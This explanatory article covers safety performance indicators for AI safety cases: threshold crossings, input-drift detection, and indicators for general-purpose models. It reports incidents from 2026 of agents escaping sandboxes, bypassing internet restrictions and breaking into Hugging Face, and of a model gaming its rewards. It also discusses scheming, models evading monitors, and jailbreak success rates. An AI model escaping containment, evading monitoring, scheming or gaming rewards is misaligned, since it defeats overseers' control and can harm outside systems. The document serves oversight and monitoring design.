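| No set of indicators can catch enough failures in a complex, changing world | A loss occurs with no lower-level crossing beforehand |
| Too many false claims get past their own indicators; leading indicators may predict poorly; parts of a large safety case have no indicators | A higher-level indicator crosses its threshold when no lower-level one has |
| Crossings may leave too little time to respond before a loss | An indicator crosses again before staff have finished analysing its last crossing |
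| Staff may not find the cause quickly or precisely enough | The analysis finds no conclusive cause |
| Correlations between crossings may not reveal changes in the system; other data may not improve the indicators | Lower-level crossings continue, and neither their correlations nor the extra data explain them |
| The response may be late or ineffective | The same indicator crosses again after the response |
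| The revised set of indicators may be no better | Higher-level crossings still come as a surprise |
| Restrictions on use may not be enough | Crossings continue at the same level or higher up despite the restrictions |

If nobody can find the cause of a threshold crossing, the system needs better diagnostics. If crossings continue under restrictions, the operator has to tighten the restrictions at once and may have to ground the fleet.

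A loss with no earlier threshold crossing is the clearest of the eight signs, but by then somebody may be dead. The backlog of unfinished analyses is probably the most useful, because it can show that the process is failing before anyone is hurt. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a similar backlog in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Its models learn partly through reinforcement learning, in which they earn rewards for completing tasks in simulated environments. Automated monitors flagged faulty environments, but a person had to judge each flag, and by spring 2026 the faults were arriving faster than staff could filter or fix them. Partly for this reason, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments in April for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of them and required staff to recertify each repaired environment before it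 went back into training.

None of the eight signs would directly reveal a bad rebuttal. If a reviewer accepts one and closes the case, nothing happens until some indicator crosses its threshold again. Anthropic found that its reviewers had dismissed some flags as false positives when the environments were in fact flawed, so those environments stayed in training too long. A maker could check for bad rebuttals by having different people re-examine a random sample and tracking how many fail.

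Ratiu and colleagues also choose not to challenge the claim that the maker collects crossings dependably, because they consider it less uncertain. That is reasonable for cars that transmit their own logs, but not for a chatbot whose developer learns about harm from users' reports. Another problem is that the eight signs come without numbers. With a threshold as noisy as the one on the runway failover, a repeat crossing is likely even after a perfect fix. Ratiu and colleagues call their work an initial step and have not yet validated the signs in use.

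### How AI developers responded in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both interrupted work on their most capable models. OpenAI explained its summer pauses in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic covered its own in a post about its RL environments.

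| Response | Cause | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses work on its Astra model that falls short of new security controls (7 August) | A preset capability threshold that OpenAI couldn't rule out | Moving each piece of work to the stricter controls |
| OpenAI pauses RL training of models meant for release for two weeks (announced 18 August) | A break-in by its agents at the AI company Hugging Face, plus the early evidence about Astra | Hardened training environments and wider monitoring |
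| OpenAI holds back its largest planned RL run | The same | New safety and security requirements; restarted 28 August |
| OpenAI pauses training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models (September) | An agent that got round internet restrictions | Repairs and attempts to break the new defences; resumed 1 October |
| Anthropic pauses cyber evaluations of unreleased models | Claude models that entered real computer systems during tests | New monitoring, stronger isolation and rules for outside testers |
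| Anthropic pauses higher-risk RL environments for several weeks | The same | A new classifier, though some environments were still on hold on 31 August |

Only the Astra pause of 7 August began with a preset threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines a "Critical" level for models that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI judges whether a model has reached this level from tests and expert opinion before release, so it isn't a field indicator. Like one, though, it can disprove a safety claim, in this case that a model lacks the capability, and it comes with a required response. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework obliged the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

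OpenAI acted as soon as it could not rule out a crossing, and 25 days later it announced that Astra did meet the threshold. If it had waited for confirmation, work on Astra could have continued under the older controls for most of August. Acting unless a crossing can be ruled out is stricter than either of the two readings of a crossing, and it makes sense where the possible harm is much greater than the harm of a delay.

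Developers have also responded to problems they found internally. In February, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was gaming its rewards and went back to a checkpoint from three days earlier. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described pausing access to a long-running model after limited internal use revealed kinds of failure that pre-release tests had missed.

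The September pause is the closest match to Koopman and Kane's reading. OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. An assumption that allows no exceptions has a threshold of zero, so a single agent disproved it. OpenAI stopped the run, said it would not resume training that model, and then paused the rest, although it could have argued that the agent had only sent questions to a public chatbot and that the training rewards already penalised such behaviour.

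When OpenAI announced the pause, it also said it would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and carrying out more red-teaming. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that, in the red-teaming, the company's test agents found previously unknown flaws and misconfigurations that let them escape their sandboxes and reach the internet. Repairing only the original gap would have left these weaknesses open.

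The first few hours went less well. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were confused about whether to stop it. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. In August, OpenAI had announced that for its highest-priority alerts, the safety, security and research teams should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a good rule because the teams pause when they are in doubt instead of discussing further. If it applied to the September alert, the stop took about five times as long as the rule allows. The time from alert to stop would also be a useful indicator.

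Before the Hugging Face break-in, staff had more freedom to wait. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that on-call staff had judged that the evaluation did not need to stop, and OpenAI later conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. This case and the flags that Anthropic's reviewers wrongly dismissed are some evidence for strict defaults, at least where a problem can grow within hours. We can't tell from them how often reviewers get such decisions wrong, because correct dismissals rarely become public.

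Both companies write that "we" paused the work, but neither names the person or committee that decided. They also judged for themselves when it was safe to resume. In a separate pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched all the ones affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

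Crossing a preset threshold can also trigger only a weak response. Under Anthropic's current safety policy, crossing the threshold for automated AI research commits the company to pursue goals from a public roadmap. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic describes those goals as "no hard commitments". An outsider therefore can't tell in advance what the company would have to do if the threshold were crossed.

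The pauses mostly ended when the companies decided that particular safeguards were ready. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, supported this approach, arguing that labs need enough time to meet a reasonable safety bar, not a fixed delay (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Anthropic restarted most of its RL training but held back some high-risk environments until staff could review them by hand, and others until an updated classifier was ready. That is more proportionate than restarting everything on one date.

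To check its fixes for the long-running model, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal environments in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new controls caught far more of the bad actions, and the company considered the ones they missed low in severity, IT Brief New Zealand reported. A replay can show within days that a known failure has become less likely, while field data on a rare event might take months. But a replay can't test for failures that nobody has recorded, so the indicator has to keep running after the review closes.

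## How can input drift and declining performance be detected after deployment?

Most safety cases for machine-learning systems assume that the test results still describe the system in use. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) states that a model should perform as well as it did in testing as long as the data it receives match its training data. If the data change, performance can collapse. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy therefore count a changed operating context as counter-evidence even before anyone has seen an error.

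The most direct indicator of declining performance compares the current error rate with the one measured in testing. This requires labels, the correct answers for recent inputs, which often arrive late or never. A lender, for example, learns whether it was right about a borrower only when the borrower repays the loan or defaults. Engineers have the inputs immediately, so they try to infer performance from them, but this can work only for some kinds of drift.

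### Three kinds of drift

Imagine a chatbot that tells people with symptoms whether to see a doctor. After release, three different things can change:

| What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs (covariate shift) | The correct answer to any given question | More people write in Hindi |
| The mix of outcomes (label shift) | How people describe each condition | A heatwave makes emergencies a larger share of the questions |
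| The relation between input and correct answer (concept shift) | Possibly everything the developer can see | Dengue reaches a region, so "fever and aching joints" now calls for a blood test instead of rest |

A change in the mix of outcomes can do harm that barely shows in overall accuracy. Suppose the chatbot recognises 90% of emergencies and correctly classifies 95% of other questions. If emergencies rise from 1% to 3% of questions, accuracy falls only from 94.95% to 94.85%, but missed emergencies triple, from 10 to 30 per 10,000 questions.

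In practice, one cause often produces several of these changes at once. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter to the New England Journal of Medicine, lists causes that hospitals should look out for. They include new scanners, a new coding system for diagnoses, a merger that brings in rural patients, and a celebrity's diagnosis, which may prompt people with few or no symptoms to get checked.

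### Testing whether the inputs have changed

Statisticians have several tests for whether the questions from before release and the questions from last week come from the same source.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares old and new questions on one numerical feature at a time, such as length. For every length, it calculates the share of old questions and the share of new questions up to that length, and its result is the largest gap between the two shares. When there are many features, engineers run one test for each and require stronger evidence in each, because otherwise some tests would raise false alarms by chance.

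Maximum mean discrepancy compares all the features together. It needs a function that scores how similar two questions are, and it combines three averages:

```
MMD² = average similarity between two old questions
     + average similarity between two new questions
     − 2 × average similarity between an old and a new question
```

If nothing has changed, old questions are about as similar to new ones as to each other, so the result is close to zero.

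In a classifier two-sample test, engineers train a second model on half the data to classify questions as old or new. If its accuracy on the other half is better than coin-flipping by more than luck would explain, the inputs have changed. The test also picks out the questions that look most typical of the new period, which a person can then read.

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared such tests on photographs and handwritten digits that they had altered in various ways. The classifier test needed a lot of data, detecting 21% of the changes from 100 new images and 67% from 10,000. Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests did best when applied to the monitored model's output probabilities, which a team already has, instead of to the images. They detected 47% of the changes from 100 images and 79% from 10,000. All the methods performed poorly when only a tenth of the images had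 changed.

With enough data, the test has the opposite problem and flags differences too small to matter. With 1,000 old and 1,000 new questions, a gap of about 6 percentage points is significant at the 5% level in a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. With a million of each, 0.2 points is enough. No two weeks of traffic are identical, so a busy chatbot would fail the test nearly every week. Rabanser and colleagues saw this with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits whose training and test images are supposed to be interchangeable. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below their threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵, but their check for harmful changes found this one harmless.

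One remedy is to set a limit on the size of the change instead of its statistical significance. Many teams use the population stability index (PSI), which sorts a feature into ranges and sums (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share) over them. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) simulated 30-day monitoring periods and found that PSI gave frequent false alarms with fewer than about 200 samples at a time. By an approximate calculation with ten ranges and a limit of 0.1, a common choice, a batch of 100 inputs with no drift exceeds the limit about a third of the time, and a batch of 200 about 2% of the time. Engineers start to ignore these alarms when they receive too many.

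Even a large, real change in inputs may not reduce performance. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects taken from one side and tested it on photographs taken from the other. Their tests detected the difference easily, but the classifier was as accurate as before. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) likewise describes measures of input drift as only weakly correlated with loss of performance.

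### Estimating accuracy without new labels

A more useful approach is to work out what a change in the inputs does to accuracy. Suppose that in testing the symptom chatbot answered 95% of English questions correctly and 80% of Hindi ones. At release 10% of the questions were in Hindi, and now 40% are:

```
At release:   0.9 × 95%  +  0.1 × 80%  =  93.5%
Now:          0.6 × 95%  +  0.4 × 80%  =  89.0%
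```

Finding this 4.5-point drop required no labels for new questions. The method, called reweighting, counts each test question more or less heavily according to how common its kind has become. Here every Hindi test question counts four times as much as before (0.4/0.1) and every English one two-thirds as much (0.6/0.9). If the inputs don't fall into obvious groups, the classifier that separates old from new questions can supply the weights.

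Reweighting also gives the input indicator a justifiable threshold. If the safety case claims at least 92% accuracy, the claim fails once more than 20% of the questions are in Hindi, since 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%. Harmless fluctuations would not trigger an alarm set at a 20% Hindi share, however much data the team had.

But the estimate is less precise if the test set has few questions from the group that grew. If the engineers tested 900 English and 100 Hindi questions, the margin of error on overall accuracy grows from 1.5 points at release to more than 3 points now, so an accuracy of 92% is still barely possible. If people start writing in Tamil and the test set had no Tamil questions, reweighting the test results can't account for the change.

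Confidence-based estimates of accuracy don't need groups. Many models attach a probability to each answer. If these probabilities match how often the answers are right, so that answers given 80% are right 80% of the time, their average is an estimate of accuracy. Engineers can check the match on test data, but drift can break it, for example if the chatbot misreads unfamiliar slang and is just as confident as before. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) includes confidence among several proxies that may work well in practice but come with no guarantee.

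The Hindi share is measured, so it can serve as an indicator for the claim that the test questions represent actual use. The 89% can't serve as an indicator, because it is based on the assumption that the chatbot still does as well in each language as it did in testing.

### A change that only labels reveal

Now suppose the mix stays at 60/40 but dengue spreads in the region where most of the Hindi speakers live. The chatbot still advises rest for fever and aching joints, and its accuracy on Hindi questions falls from 80% to 60%. Overall accuracy is now 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 60%, or 81%, while the reweighted estimate is still 89%.

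Even a better estimator couldn't find the missing eight points if the questions haven't changed. The chatbot receives the same questions and gives the same answers with the same confidence, so the unlabelled data look the same as they would have without dengue. Only the correct answers have changed, and the data don't include them. In practice, an outbreak would probably bring more questions about fever, which an input test might detect. The developer would then know that fever had become a more common topic, but not that the advice was now wrong.

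A small labelled sample would show whether performance has fallen. If doctors check 200 random answers, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate will detect a fall from 89% to 81% more than nine times in ten. Checking 50 Hindi answers detects the fall in that group about as reliably, because it is much larger. A team on a small budget should therefore sample each important group separately. Samples this small can detect changes in common errors like these, but not in one-in-a-million harms.

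Rabanser and colleagues also found that labelling 0.1% to 1% of the data was enough to approximate accuracy well. They labelled the inputs that looked least like the old ones. This is a good way to find out whether a change is harmful, but it measures accuracy on the most unusual inputs and may understate accuracy on the rest.

### The sepsis alert that Michigan switched off

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and many American hospitals use a model from the software company Epic to warn staff which patients may have it. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan's hospital paused the alerts because nurses said there were too many.

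Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. They compared a week three weeks before each system's first COVID-19 case with a week three weeks after it:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital per day | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

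Part of the rise in the share came from a change in the mix of patients. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so many of the healthier patients were gone. But even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the share would have risen only to 14% (953 out of 6,634). The other 410 alerts a day must have come from new or sicker patients.

The sources interpret this somewhat differently. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the Michigan committee that switched the model off, call the alerts spurious and write that the pandemic had fundamentally changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would be concept shift. Wong and colleagues are more cautious because they didn't measure the model's accuracy, and they note that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are overstretched. We can't tell from the alert counts alone which account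 is right, because very sick patients and misread fevers would both raise them.

Switching the model off was still reasonable, because the hospital didn't need to know the cause to see that nurses couldn't use the alerts. An indicator might have helped it act slightly sooner. Across the 24 hospitals, the share of patients with an alert was 9% or 10% in each of the eight weeks before the first case. It rose to 11% in the second week of the pandemic, 15% in the third and 21% in the fourth. It would have crossed a 12% threshold in the third week, although Michigan's own figures may have differed from the average.

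Slow drift is much harder for staff to notice. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* applied a sepsis model built on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 to patients from 2017–2019. Per 100 patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed one more case and gave seven more false alarms. If such a decline is spread over nearly a decade, nurses see no sudden change to complain about.

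### Raising an alarm only when drift does harm

Since 2021, researchers have developed tests that run continuously, ignore harmless drift and control the false-alarm rate. Most build on *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021). Its monitor calculates an upper bound on the error rate before release and a lower bound on the average error rate since release. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a tolerance chosen in advance. The lower bound is a confidence sequence, so the team can check it as often as it likes. The method needs labels for at least some of the data, though they can arrive late.

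Amoukou and colleagues at J.P. Morgan developed a method for detecting harmful shifts without labels after release. They train a second model to predict where the deployed model will make large errors, then track the share of inputs it flags. The second model can be fairly inaccurate, since it only has to rank inputs roughly by risk. In tests with artificial shifts, the method detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler version that tracked the average predicted error detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false.

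In models that predicted people's incomes from census data, the method detected only 48% of harmful real-world shifts between American states and years, though fewer than 2% of its alarms were false. An alarm was therefore trustworthy in these tests, but the absence of one was only weak evidence that no harmful shift had occurred. The control of false alarms also depends on the second model not wrongly flagging more low-error inputs after release than before, which nobody can check without labels. And because the second model receives only the inputs, it would miss the dengue problem as well.

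*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) reports a similar limit for models that make predictions from tables of data. The best detector in its comparison still raised false alarms on a minority of harmless shifts, and the paper describes this as about the best possible result for a monitor that has access only to inputs.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few human labels with many from another model. Suppose a judge model checks 10,000 of the symptom chatbot's answers and marks 8% wrong. Doctors check 500 other answers and find 11% wrong, but the judge marks only 7% of those 500 wrong. The judge underestimates the error rate by 4 points, so the corrected estimate is 12%. The correction removes the judge's bias on average, even if the judge is poor. A better judge makes the estimate more precise,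 so a decline in performance triggers the alarm sooner.

In their test with images, they gradually added noise until the average error rate passed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor using only human labels raised one at about step 800. A monitor with no labels never raised an alarm.

The gain from the extra labels was fairly small. Another weakness of these monitors is that they track the average error since release. If a chatbot makes errors 5% of the time for a year and the rate then jumps to 15%, the average takes another 91 days to cross a limit of 7%, even if every error is known immediately. A CUSUM doesn't have this weakness. Teams using the newer methods should probably restart the average at regular intervals and allow for the additional false alarms.

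Other methods also try to identify the kind of drift. According to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), a 2025 method by Prinster and colleagues adapts to mild changes in the inputs, raises an alarm for harmful ones, and diagnoses whether the cause is concept shift or an extreme change in the inputs. The paper also argues that none of the recent methods connects an alarm to a required response, so a maker would have to add that connection itself.

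### Language models and open text

Drift in language-model use is harder to measure because the inputs are free text and the range of uses keeps growing. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) found that prompts changed significantly over time and differed between user groups and regions. Its distance measures don't show what changed, so it also pairs typical old prompts with the least familiar new ones for people to read. One prompt it lists for high-volume users is a template with a slot for a message that needs a short reply, which looks more like input from a script than from a person typing.

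To apply the input tests to text, engineers first convert each prompt into a list of numbers (an embedding) that roughly represents its meaning. Some different prompts get nearly the same numbers. Rabanser and colleagues point out that inputs can therefore drift while their compressed versions barely change. They think this is very unlikely unless somebody is trying to cause it, and they don't offer their method as a defence against attackers. But chatbots have attackers, who may reword a dangerous request to resemble ordinary ones.

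New tools and new groups of users pose a different problem because no test results exist for them. Suppose the developer of the symptom chatbot lets it read users' medical records, and conversations that use the records soon make up 10% of traffic. If accuracy on everything else is 89%, overall accuracy could range from 80% (if every answer that uses the records is wrong) to 90% (if every one is right). The share of untested traffic is therefore a useful indicator. If the safety case requires 85% accuracy, that share must stay below about 4.5% until someone tests the new use.

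Labels are also harder to define for open text, since two doctors may disagree about whether an answer was good enough. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by testing their method on a small language model that answered benchmark questions with known answers. They made the questions suddenly harder at step 200, and the average error rate passed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for human labels alone. Stronger judge models raised the alarm sooner, the best at about step 450. Most of the experiments also allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is generous.

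Each step used one human label, so in this test the best judge still needed about 170 labels after the limit had been passed. A team that labels ten conversations a day would wait two and a half weeks, and the chatbot might have two more tools by then. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that a model in a new clinical setting should first run without showing its output to clinicians. A chatbot developer could similarly give each new tool to a small group of users and have people label a few hundred of their conversations before releasing it to everyone else. Those conversations would provide the test results needed for reweighting.

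## Why are indicators hard to choose for general-purpose AI?

The symptom chatbot does one job, so its developer can define a wrong answer and pay doctors to check a sample. The model it runs on may also write software, tutor schoolchildren and run errands on the web as an agent, taking actions by itself. Such a model is general-purpose, because it can do many kinds of task and people use it in settings its developer did not choose. This makes it harder to decide what an indicator should count, what to divide the count by and where to get the data, all of which a robotaxi operator can answer fairly well.

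### What a robotaxi fleet has that a chatbot lacks

A robotaxi company decides which streets, speeds and weather its cars drive in, so its safety case can describe those conditions and an indicator can show when the cars meet others. The developer of a general-purpose model chooses few of the conditions it is used in. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), mostly at the Australian research agency CSIRO, add in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that the developer doesn't fully choose the model's capabilities either. Engineers design an aircraft to a specification, but AI developers train a model first and then find out what it can do, sometimes only after release. A limit of about 4.5% on untested traffic made sense for the symptom chatbot, but a general-purpose model would have a large share of untested traffic from the first day, most of it harmless requests for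 help with things like homework and holiday plans.

Kilometres are a good measure of exposure for a robotaxi because risk grows roughly with distance. A human would otherwise have driven many of the same trips, which also provides a benchmark. A chatbot's developer could divide by users, conversations or messages, and the choice can reverse the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that many users switch between January and June from short chats to long jobs for agents:

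| | January | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful events | 20 | 40 | doubled |
| Per million users (10 million in both months) | 2 | 4 | doubled |
| Per million conversations (100 million, then 50 million) | 0.2 | 0.8 | up fourfold |
| Per billion messages (1 billion, then 5 billion) | 20 | 8 | down 60% |

With a threshold of ten events per billion messages, the indicator would go from failing to passing while the number of harmful events doubled.

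The safety claim has to determine the indicator's unit. A claim about the risk to a typical user calls for events per user, but no rate is suitable for the largest harms. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. One such incident would be unacceptable whether the model had held a million conversations or a trillion, so these harms need leading indicators.

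People also mostly agree on what a crash is, but AI developers don't agree on what counts as a severe harm, even at the extreme end. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes xAI's limit of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage. It also quotes OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, which refers to thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. An incident that killed 60 people and did little other damage would count under OpenAI's newer document but not under the older one or xAI's.

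Disagreement is worse for subtler harms such as manipulation, because a persuasive political message may be legitimate or part of a covert campaign. OpenAI describes its approach to harmful manipulation as exploratory and suggests that monitoring after release may address it better than tests before release. If so, field data would matter most for a harm that people find especially hard to define.

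A robotaxi's sensors usually record its crashes, but a chatbot's logs end when the user closes the window. If somebody uses the chatbot's answers to make a weapon, the harm may come a year later, and investigators may never learn that a chatbot was involved. The developer can count suspicious requests, but it needs a separate argument to connect them with harm.

Chatbots also have adversaries. People who want dangerous help look for gaps in the safeguards and share what they find, whereas nobody changes roadworks to fool a self-driving car. Three million past conversations without a harmful event give little reassurance about next week if somebody posts a working jailbreak tomorrow. Similarly, in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, Anthropic says it expects to keep meeting its recommended standard for safeguards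 against chemical and biological weapons but won't guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting.

A robotaxi fleet's logs are held by one operator, but the data on a general-purpose model may be scattered. Suppose a law firm builds an assistant on another company's model. The firm sees how its lawyers use the assistant, but Lee and colleagues point out that the supplier may change the model and the firm can't control that. The supplier may see the requests but not what the lawyers do with the answers. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can run it on their own computers. The developer then receives no logs and can't recall the model, so its indicators have to rely on outside evidence such as police reports and research on online forums.

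Finally, developers release new model versions every few weeks, which leaves little time to collect data on any one of them. The claims also change. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into force between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and each revision could remove or reword a claim that an indicator was tied to.

### Candidate indicators for three kinds of argument

Stelling and colleagues note that safety cases for the most capable models typically use inability arguments (the model can't do anything dangerous enough), control arguments (safeguards prevent harm even if the model could cause it) or alignment arguments (the model is unlikely to attempt harm). Each kind of argument needs a different indicator. The indicators below are illustrations, and their numbers are invented unless a source is named.

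For an inability argument, a developer could borrow a limit from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which places a model in a dangerous tier for hacking when it can solve, half the time, challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Suppose the safety case claims that a model is below this tier because it reached only three hours in pre-release tests. After release, users attach new tools and write better prompts, which may bring out more capability. OpenAI already treats a one-time capability test as a lower bound for this reason. The indicator could be the longest challenge that anyone, inside or outside the company, has got the model to solve half the time. A threshold of five hours would leave some time to add safeguards. This indicator needs no unit of exposure and doesn't require anyone to be harmed first.

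The weakness is that the number depends on how hard people try. It stays at three hours if nobody tries hard, and a criminal who reaches nine has no reason to announce it. A developer should therefore record how many hours of effort went into each result. Five hundred hours of skilled effort without improvement would be reasonable evidence for the claim, but two hours would be almost none.

For safeguards against misuse, Stelling and colleagues give "jailbreak success rate must be <1%" as an example of a measurable threshold. It would support the claim that users can't reliably get dangerous help. But an average can hide a high success rate among the users who matter most. Suppose that 9,900 of 10,000 attempts come from casual users, who succeed 0.2% of the time, and 100 come from experts, who succeed half the time. That makes about 70 successes, or 0.7%, so the indicator passes although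 the safeguards barely slow down an expert. Even if each attempt has only an independent 1% chance, somebody who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The threshold should therefore apply separately to skilled, persistent attackers.

Anthropic has a goal that could supply a second indicator. It wants its own red team to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programme together. Suppose that in one quarter the red team finds 60 jailbreaks and outsiders find 40, of which 12 are on both lists. The red team had found only 30% of the outsiders' jailbreaks, which would fail a threshold of, say, 70%. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many exist, by the method ecologists use to count fish in a lake:

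```
total ≈ 60 × 40 / 12 = 200
found by somebody = 60 + 40 − 12 = 88
still unknown ≈ 112
```

The estimate assumes that the two groups search independently, but both probably find the easy jailbreaks, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. The count also leaves out jailbreaks that outsiders keep to themselves.

Other safeguards are meant to contain the model itself. For example, a developer might claim that its monitoring would catch an agent trying to leave a test environment. The simplest indicator is the share of agent activity that the monitoring covers, with a threshold of 100%. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that OpenAI admitted it had never been monitoring the model that escaped, so this indicator would have missed its threshold before the break-in. OpenAI has since made closer monitoring mandatory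 for its most capable training runs, which takes roughly 20% more computing. Coverage doesn't measure whether a monitor would recognise a problem, so the developer also needs to plant known problems and count how many the monitor catches.

Alignment arguments are the hardest to connect to field data. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety research group, that cut a model's rate of scheming in tests from over 10% to under 1%. Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. The 1% would be a poor field threshold because researchers often build such tests to tempt the model, so the rate in ordinary use should be much lower. If agents carried out a million tasks a day and schemed in 0.5% of them, they would stay within the threshold while scheming 5,000 times a day. A better threshold would come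 from a small release in which people closely review a sample of ordinary tasks. The claim would be that agents exceed their permissions no more often in wide use than they did in that sample.

This indicator counts only misbehaviour that somebody notices. OpenAI has a risk tier for models that can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read their written reasoning. Once a model reaches that tier, a falling count may mean either that it misbehaves less or that it hides its misbehaviour better. The alignment indicator therefore depends on an inability claim, that the model can't fool its monitors, and should no longer be used once that claim fails.

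### Key risk indicators and key control indicators

AI developers and their critics often use two terms from risk management. Stelling and colleagues define a key risk indicator as a measurable proxy for the level of risk, such as a model's score on hacking challenges. A key control indicator is a measurable proxy for how well the safeguards work, such as the jailbreak success rate. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must meet its own threshold, and a developer that can't achieve this should pause development or deployment.

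Reaching the threshold of a key risk indicator doesn't necessarily falsify a safety case, because the case may already rely on safeguards instead of the model's inability to cause harm. Missing the threshold of a key control indicator is more serious, because the case relies on protection that the safeguards aren't providing. Either can serve as a safety performance indicator if someone measures it on the released system and ties it to a claim in the safety case.

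Stelling and colleagues, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the published safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria. The median company scored 18%. Anthropic had the highest score at 34% and Cohere the lowest at 8%, but a company that combined the best practice of all 12 would have scored 54%. The results on monitoring were mostly poor:

| What the framework should commit to | Scores |
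|---|---|
| Monitoring key risk indicators | 0% to 64%, with Anthropic highest |
| Checking that safeguards stay effective | At most 43% (Anthropic and OpenAI); six companies at 10% or lower |
| Numerical thresholds for safeguards against misuse | No company above 10% |
| Tracking outside changes, such as more skilled attackers | Ten of 12 companies at 10% or lower |
| Looking for new kinds of risk after release | Nine of 12 companies at 10% or lower |

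The frameworks cover monitoring what a model can do more fully than monitoring whether its safeguards still work. After release, a model's capabilities may change slowly while attackers learn quickly, so I expect safeguards to need more frequent checks than capabilities.

The scores measure written commitments, and a company may monitor more than it promises in public. SaferAI chose the criteria, and scoring involved judgement. Stelling and colleagues say low scores may be natural in such a young field. Some of the documents, including Anthropic's, have since changed.

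### What the largest developers promise

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models' capabilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk. It promises to keep its practices in line with each report or to disclose noteworthy departures. It also promises that its classifiers guarding against chemical and biological weapons will stay at least as robust as its first generation of "Constitutional Classifiers". That commitment has the form of a threshold, but Anthropic's policy gives no figure and no test for comparing newer classifiers with the first generation.

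The policy does have a numerical trigger for the automation of AI research, a doubling of the pace of AI progress. For example, if effective computing power would normally grow ninefold in a year, the trigger would be about 81-fold growth, or two years' progress in one. The company can watch this key risk indicator in its own research and across the industry, but it can't show whether the safeguards on a released model still hold.

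An older version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy came closer to the safety performance indicators in UL 4600. According to Stelling and colleagues, it required Anthropic to specify in advance, for models under ASL-3 protections, what empirical evidence would show that the system was operating within the accepted range of risk, and to review the system's performance regularly. The main sections of version 3.4 no longer contain this requirement.

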